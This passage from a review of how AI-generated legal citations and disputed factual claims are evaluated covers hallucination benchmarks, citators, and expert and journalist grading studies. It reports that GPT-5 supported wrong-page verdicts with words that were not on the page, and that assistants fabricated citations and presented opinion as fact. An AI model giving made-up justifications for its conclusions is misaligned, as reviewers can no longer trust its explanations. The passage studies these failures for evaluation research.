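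When *p* is 0.15%, roughly the sparse graph's share, an article with 1,000 citations has a 78% chance of being in the graph, and one with 100 has a 14% chance. Ovcharov used this formula to simulate smaller versions of the dense graph. At the size of the sparse graph, the simulated scores differed from the real ones by an average of 1.8 percentage points, although the simulation used no information about which model was more accurate. About 9.6 million records, twenty times as many as the sparse graph had, would have brought all four scores within five points of their final values.

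Ovcharov checked 54 citations flagged by the sparse graph against a separate registry of legislation. All 54 named real articles, which confirmed that the flags were wrong. The citations came from a fifth system, which Ovcharov left out of the comparison because it searched the same court decisions that the graph was made from. An earlier version of the paper treated the sparse graph's rates as hallucination rates and the 54 false alarms as a sign of healthy caution.

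The dense graph flagged only four citations. Two were fabricated, including article 393 of a housing code that ends at article 193. One was a real article that no decision in the graph cited. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, which may be a repealed article.

The dense graph can therefore find fabrications, but it can't show which model fabricates least. Each model had exactly one missing citation, so their scores differ almost entirely because of the averaging. Nova Lite's missing citation must have been the only citation in its answer, which scored zero, while the other models' missing citations were in answers that also cited real articles. When Ovcharov redrew the 100 questions at random 5,000 times, no two models differed reliably at any graph size.

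More questions would help, but an evaluator would need about 12,000 independent citations from each model, or roughly 3,000 answers, to distinguish a fabrication rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% with the usual 80% chance of success. Even then, the ranking would not reflect cases where a model cites a real article for the wrong point or after its repeal, which Ovcharov considers the more common errors in practice.

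The fabrication rate may also be somewhat higher than the rate measured with the dense graph. That graph contains some articles that don't exist, because of mistakes in extracting them from decisions, and the program looked up only citations to the constitution and 16 legal codes. Nobody can rerun the comparison with the sparse graph, because a routine update overwrote the sparse graph. Anyone who publishes such a rate should also state the size and date of the database.

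### Errors planted in real briefs

To test the checks that require reading, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from the 2012–2021 briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are the models' answers about holdings, taken from the study by Dahl and colleagues, which the researchers had checked by hand. Of the 4,499 citations in the set, 1,107 contain an error.

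The researchers ran five models as agents on 390 of the texts. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. Each agent listed every citation, quotation and stated holding in the text and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then repeatedly chose one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or searching within a decision, and updated the list after each one. Agents were limited to 30 steps per text, and GPT-5 took 15.3 on average.

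In one example, GPT-5 searched CourtListener for *Walters v. Benedict College*, which had only a Westlaw number, and found nothing. It then searched the web, found another court's filing that cited the same case, and marked the citation as correct.

The table shows recall, which here means the share of errors that the agent flagged.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
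|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | random volume and page numbers in a made-up series | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong case name | swapped the name or reference with another real case's | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong page | changed the page to an earlier one in the same decision | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented holding | changed its meaning, or used a model's false statement | 83.2% | 60.3% |

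The perfect scores for non-existent cases overstate the agent's ability, because a citation to an invented series is easy to recognise as fake. Models that invent cases tend to place them in real series, where the agent also has to decide whether a missing case is fake or just absent from the database.

### What the scores mean for a clerk

With search tools, GPT-5's overall recall was 84.4%, compared with 58.2% without them. Its F1 score was only 55.0% because its precision, here meaning the share of its flags that pointed to real errors, was 40.8%. These percentages imply that GPT-5 caught 265 of 314 errors and raised about 385 false alarms.

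Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One brief, for example, cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. The researchers found more than ten such errors and corrected the labels, but they reviewed only GPT-5's flags about missing cases, names and quotations, so a few of the remaining false alarms about pages and holdings may also be real mistakes.

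About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, a much higher share than a court would normally see. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false. The paper gives a false-alarm rate only for the 132 correct citations in the test that are missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them. The next table applies this rate to all correct citations in a batch of 1,000.

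| Share of citations that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 211 of 250 | 188 | 53% |
| 5% | 42 of 50 | 238 | 15% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 248 | 3% |

The 25% rate may be too high for cases in CourtListener. However, the benchmark's measured precision implies nearly four false flags for every ten correct citations, partly because the agent can flag a name, a quotation and a holding separately. So the table probably doesn't understate GPT-5's performance.

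If 5% of 1,000 citations were wrong, a clerk who checked only the 280 flagged ones would find 42 of the 50 errors and miss the other eight. The flags would therefore be useful for deciding what to read first. But a flag would be very poor grounds for accusing a lawyer, because 238 of the 280 flagged citations would be correct.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's agent program Claude Code, had the best F1 score, 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. It would waste less of a clerk's time, but it missed more than a third of the errors. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't suit a court that would rather check extra citations than rely on a false one.

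GPT-5 missed 49 errors, of which 25 were wrong pages and 22 were misrepresented holdings. In 18 of the 49 cases, it ran out of steps before finishing the check. Checking whole briefs would make this problem worse, because the typical text in the test had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

### Reading the right page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on wrong pages to missing information. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) removed this obstacle by giving models the text of the cited page along with the passage that cited it. Verma tested the models on about 2,750 citations from US court opinions and briefs, after changing some of them to a different case or a different page of the same case.

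The models caught at least 93% of the citations that Verma had switched to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5 caught 55.5% in the opinions, about the same as its 52.8% in LePhantomCite. The tests differ, but better access to page numbers would probably not solve the problem by itself.

Some of the altered pages may support the point by chance, which would make these results look worse than they are. Three legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

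The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, a brief quoted a rule about reading statements in context, and Verma changed the citation to point to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with words that weren't on the page. GPT-5 invented similar support for about two-thirds of the errors it missed, so a reviewer can't rely on its explanations.

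An ordinary text search could catch many of these mistakes. Of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted as the source of a quotation, 92% didn't contain the quoted words. The search would have to allow for scanning errors and for words that lawyers change in brackets.

Telling the models to check the specific page raised recall by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions but also raised false alarms. For GPT-5, recall rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and the share of valid citations it rejected rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Under the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4.1% of valid citations but caught only 36.5% of the wrong pages.

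### Claims about New York cases

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a court decision supports a claim when they have the whole decision. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses explanatory parentheticals, the short notes after a citation that tell the reader what the case held. The researchers collected real examples from briefs filed with New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. They then had a model write 849 supported claims in the same style about 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025.

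The model also wrote false versions of these claims in seven ways, four that contradict the decision and three that add something it doesn't mention. This produced 3,396 claims, half contradicted by the decision, a quarter supported by it and a quarter not found in it. The table shows how often seven models labeled each kind of false claim correctly.

| Change to the claim | Right label | Average accuracy |
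|---|---|---|
| Alters a condition in the rule | contradicted | 97% |
| Reverses the outcome | contradicted | 96% |
| Swaps a person, statute or other named item | contradicted | 91% |
| Attributes the majority's view to a dissent, or the reverse | contradicted | 86% |
| Adds a plausible detail, such as a sentence length | not found | 81% |
| Says the court declined to address an argument nobody raised | not found | 80% |
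| Adds a precedent that the decision doesn't cite | not found | 72% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models labeled 15.4% of the "not found" claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted claims. Llama made this mistake on almost half of the "not found" claims, though its overall error rate was 19%.

These results are much better than those on wrong pages, partly because the task is easier. A model wrote the supported claims directly from the decision, while a lawyer may cite a case by analogy. Gemini 3 Flash also extracted the examples from the briefs and seems to have written the claims, which may help explain why it ranked first.

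Some labels are also stricter than a lawyer's judgment would be. One claim describes an appeal about leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone. It is labeled "not found" because the decision doesn't name the offense and gives only the number of the traffic law that covers it. Most of the models accepted the claim, and a lawyer who knew the law might do the same.

### Finding out whether a case is still good law

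None of these tests covers the last check, whether a case is still good law. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that records how later decisions treat a case. The best known are *Shepard's* from LexisNexis and KeyCite from Westlaw. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions on appeal. Its researchers decided against a search tool covering all case law because it could return cases that are no longer good law.

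Models are not yet a good substitute for a citator. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models 236 Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones and asked which cases each one had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all the right cases 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 did much worse on decisions from before 1882 (35%) than on those since 1954 (82%). When the researchers named the overruled case and asked GPT-5 to confirm that the decision had overruled it, GPT-5 wrongly answered no for 55 of the 236 decisions.

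Courts can also weaken a precedent without overruling it. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) asked models to classify how a later decision had treated a case. The best accuracy was 79.1% with five broad categories and 67.7% with detailed labels. The models were given the relevant paragraphs, so a system that first had to find the later decision would probably do worse. The researchers also note that earlier studies found many missing or wrong labels in the commercial citators.

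### Who can run these checks

The best legal databases are expensive. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query, while PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page. CourtListener is free, but it has gaps and doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Free Law Project (2025) described work on an open citator that would flag cases that later courts had questioned, criticized or overruled.

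According to Liu and colleagues, people without a lawyer are the most likely to rely on a model for drafting. They are also the least likely to have a subscription, and a free checker that treats every missing case as fake would reject some of their correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the correct citations that were missing from CourtListener.

An Ontario tribunal has said that a simple search of CanLII, Canada's free national legal database, is enough to check whether a case exists. But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so a person has to do the search.

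### What a human reviewer must still do

A reviewer who gets a "not found" result has to try another database before treating the case as invented. If the case exists, the reviewer has to read the cited page and enough of the surrounding decision to tell whether the passage states the court's holding, a party's argument or a dissenting judge's view. The reviewer also has to compare quotations with the original, look up the case in a citator, and read any later decision that may have weakened it. If the program skipped statutes or short forms such as "id.", the reviewer has to check those separately.

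Reviewers can use flags to decide which citations to read first, but they still need to read an unflagged citation if the argument depends on it. US lawyers have a professional duty to confirm that their sources support what they tell a court, and Verma suggests that they may also have to check their opponents' citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court declined to order payment to the opposing lawyers over a brief with invented citations, partly because those lawyers had not alerted the court to the invented citations.

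## Evaluating claims on which sources or experts disagree

Two court decisions can both be real and correctly described, yet contradict each other. The same is true of medical guidelines and news reports. An evaluator has to decide what "supported" means when good evidence conflicts.

### Four situations

Claims can be disputed for different reasons, and the reason determines what an evaluator can check.

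| Situation | Example | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict on a matter of fact | The White House said in 2025 that its new tariffs matched those of US trading partners, and several economists rejected this | how the government calculated the tariffs |
| Experts disagree on interpretation | In January 2015, US appeals courts were split on whether the Constitution required states to let same-sex couples marry | what each court held and where its decision applied |
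| The answer has changed | In 2017, US cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 | which guideline applied on the date in question |
| The question turns on values | Should voters have to show photo ID? | facts used in the argument, such as the effect on turnout |

The tariff example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of AI assistants' answers to news questions. In that example, Microsoft's Copilot presented the White House's explanation as fact.

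One question can involve several kinds of disagreement. Another question in the study was whether Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, was a dictator. The answer depends on facts about Hungary's courts and elections and on how political scientists define a dictatorship. An evaluator has to separate these parts before checking either.

### One claim, two courts

In September 2014, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down bans on same-sex marriage in Indiana and Wisconsin (*Baskin v. Bogan*). Two months later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the bans in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee (*DeBoer v. Snyder*). Suppose a model wrote in January 2015 that the Constitution required states to let same-sex couples marry. The table shows the verdict on this claim and its opposite under five rules.

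| Rule | The Constitution required it | The Constitution did not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Check only *Baskin* | supported | unsupported |
| Check only *DeBoer* | unsupported | supported |
| Accept a claim if any source supports it | supported | supported |
| Count conflicting evidence as unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Count legitimately disputed claims as true | true | true |

Evaluators who name one reference source take the same approach as the first two rules, while BAFE uses the third and FaStfact the fourth. The last rule comes from *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of answers about politics and current events. A memo containing only disputed claims could have a factual precision of 0% or 100%, depending on the rule.

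None of the verdicts would have shown a lawyer what to do. Federal courts in Michigan had to follow *DeBoer*, and those in Indiana had to follow *Baskin*. Counting courts wouldn't have helped either, because although three other appeals courts had also struck down bans in 2014, their decisions didn't bind judges in Michigan. The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2015 with *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

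The choice of source matters just as much in medicine. The cardiology study described earlier checked answers against European guidelines, which still put the threshold for high blood pressure at 140/90 in 2024. The claim that a patient with a steady reading of 135/85 has high blood pressure is false by that standard but true by the American one.

When a program searches the web, the search engine in effect determines which sources it uses. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten web domains the chatbots cited most were primarily in English, and English-language sources may report different figures from local ones. A verifier that searches the same way could confirm a figure that local sources dispute.

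### A label for conflicting evidence

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to add a label for it. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. Besides "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", it has the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which applies to 6% to 8% of the claims, depending on the part of the dataset.

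The label covers both claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. A reader can't tell from the label which problem a claim has.

The dataset probably also understates how often people disagree. One annotator gathered evidence and gave a verdict, and another gave a verdict from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, new annotators repeated the process, and if the new annotators also disagreed, the researchers discarded the claim. This removed badly documented claims, but it may also have removed some of the most contested ones.

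Models of the time rarely used the label for conflicting evidence correctly. Even with evidence collected by people, the researchers' own system had an F1 score of 0.15 on conflicting claims, compared with 0.74 on refuted ones. It applied the label whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support a claim and another seemed to refute it, but the label was correct for only 10% of those claims. The evidence that seemed to refute a claim often only added context.

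Newer systems have better overall scores, but these scores are a poor measure of how well a system handles contested claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists a system with 75.2% accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. A system could score 92.4% on these claims without ever using the conflict label, and would score 61% by calling every claim refuted.

The main objection to the conflict label is that it can make a weak position look as well supported as a strong one, a problem called false balance. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) told human graders to choose this label if a claim had both supporting and refuting evidence. If graders followed that instruction literally, one discredited paper linking vaccines to autism would make a settled question look open. Evaluators therefore have to weigh the quality of the evidence on each side before using the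 label.

### Attributing and dating claims

An evaluator can check who holds a disputed claim instead of whether the claim is true. In January 2015, for example, it was accurate to say that the Sixth Circuit had held that states may ban same-sex marriage, and that the Seventh Circuit had held that they may not. This works well in law, where a court's position is on record, although models also misdescribe holdings.

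A text could attribute every claim correctly and still misrepresent the balance of evidence. "Some doctors say that vaccines cause autism" is true, but it misleads a reader who doesn't know how few doctors say so. The evaluator also has to check that the text names the right person or body. In the EBU study, Google's Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported other people's criticism. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London.

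When the correct answer changes over time, the evaluator can choose a date and judge the claim by what was known then. The journalists in the EBU study judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, and they still found many outdated answers. In late May 2025, for example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on April 21. Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited their annotators to evidence published before each claim, but the limit is approximate because Google's dates for pages are sometimes wrong.

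Adding a date can also make a claim true but not useful. "As of 2016, US guidelines set the threshold at 140/90" is correct, but it doesn't answer a patient who asks today. An evaluator should therefore check that the date in the text suits the question. Place can matter as much as date. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Several models gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

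### Covering the main positions

An answer can present only one side of a dispute even if each of its claims is correct, so some evaluators grade the whole answer for balance. For example, in MJRC's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, experts in 15 countries scored chatbots on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

Wilde and colleagues score neutrality and factuality separately. Their neutrality rules depend on the request. An answer to a question about values has to be balanced, but a model asked to argue for one side should do so. The table shows the results for four models that could search the web.

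| Model | Answers that passed for neutrality | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.5 had by far the best factual score but ranked third for neutrality. The factual test can't detect one-sidedness because it counts legitimately disputed claims as true.

Grading balance is difficult because somebody has to decide which positions deserve a place and how much space each should get. Including too many positions rewards false balance, while including too few penalizes answers that mention a serious minority view. Wilde and colleagues recruited experts with a range of views and acknowledge that their rules are debatable. But the full rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't check which positions qualify.

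### Panels that report disagreement

An evaluator can also ask several experts and publish how they split. A reader learns more from "seven of ten cardiologists judged this claim correct" than from "supported." But experts may split for reasons other than a real dispute. One may have missed a source, or two may agree on the facts but differ in how strictly they apply the label.

Experts in NewsBench disagreed mostly about how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly criticize the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. At least two specialists judged each of about 300 claims, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The specialists' agreement on the claims was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed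 much better on whether an answer was neutral (0.72) and on what type of source it cited (0.83).

About a fifth of the claims were false according to the final labels. If the specialists marked claims false about that often, an alpha of 0.39 means that they agreed on roughly 80% of the claims. Alpha is low despite this agreement because it corrects for agreement by chance, which is common when two people mark most claims true.

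The specialists' strictness also affects the models' scores. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that NewsBench's automatic judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. Together, these figures imply that the experts had agreed with only about 63% of those verdicts. The benchmark counts ambiguous claims as true, so some of the "defensible" verdicts were still wrong, and the models probably made fewer false claims than the table suggests.

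Panels should record each expert's reasons as well as their vote, because the reasons show whether the experts disagree about the evidence, the wording or the standard of proof.

### Experts and crowd workers

Crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, cost less than experts but miss more errors. *LongEval* (2023) tested crowd workers and freelance professional writers on summaries with planted errors. The freelancers were right 90% of the time and the crowd workers 62%, while guessing would give about 50%. The crowd workers also agreed with each other less, scoring 0.15 on a scale similar to alpha, compared with 0.71 for the freelancers. The freelancers were skilled readers rather than subject specialists, so careful reading alone may explain much of the gap.

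Subject knowledge matters more when the evaluator has no source document to check the text against. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices. One expert rejected an answer because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break down clots.

The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 written by crowd workers in an earlier study. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and crowd workers in 20. Crowd workers more often based their choice on qualities that are easy to see, such as brevity. But the two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, so they had more room to mention accuracy.

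The experts often disagreed about which answer was better, with agreement ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. According to Xu and colleagues, one expert may value completeness more and another clarity, so disagreement doesn't mean that some of them judged badly. Asking the experts about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately would show where they differ.

### Specialists checking research reports

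Experts also make mistakes, particularly when checking a claim requires reading several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist chose three reports on questions in a field where they had published, and judged about 40 claims per report. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest and told the specialists to expect them.

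The specialists got 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims right. Planted errors appeared in 120 of them, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If any verdict other than "supported" counted as a rejection, the specialists accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

The specialists became more accurate when they reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence and changed their own verdicts only if the agent's case was stronger. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three, with a better agent in two of the three rounds. In the first round, a correct agent led the specialists to correct their verdicts on 22.4% of the hidden claims, and a wrong agent misled them on 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both the specialist and the agent were wrong, so the review didn't help.

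Huang and colleagues treat the resulting labels as provisional. Anyone whose program gives a different verdict can submit evidence against the label, and an accepted challenge changes the label before the program is scored. This suits subjects where the evidence changes, but the labels may come to favor the programs that helped revise them. The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, supplied arguments in two of the three rounds and then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, while older fact-checkers scored at most 58.5%. To limit this bias, the researchers plan to have experts review the labels again once revisions have changed more than 5% of them.

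The process took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The hidden claims had known answers, so the 90.9% measures how well experts find errors with help, not whether they would agree on a question that their field hasn't settled.

### Journalists checking news answers

In the EBU study, 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Every broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, based on real searches by its own or other audiences, and told the assistants to use its reporting where possible. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer.

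They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

| Type of issue | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sources missing or not supporting the claims | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context or too few perspectives | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact or credited to the wrong person | 6% |

The 45% is therefore not the share of answers with a false statement. Gemini also raised the total considerably, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing issues. These models are now out of date, and in the BBC's own tests the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later.

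The questions that most often led to flawed answers were mostly about changing or disputed subjects. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 40% on whether Orbán was a dictator. The rate was 9% for answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

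The journalists' standards may have affected the results too. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters' evaluations, each covering about 120 answers. With that many answers, chance would usually move a rate of 45% by no more than nine points. The assistants may have done worse in some languages, but the EBU also expects that some journalists graded more strictly than others. Having several broadcasters grade the same answers would show how much of the range comes from differences in grading.
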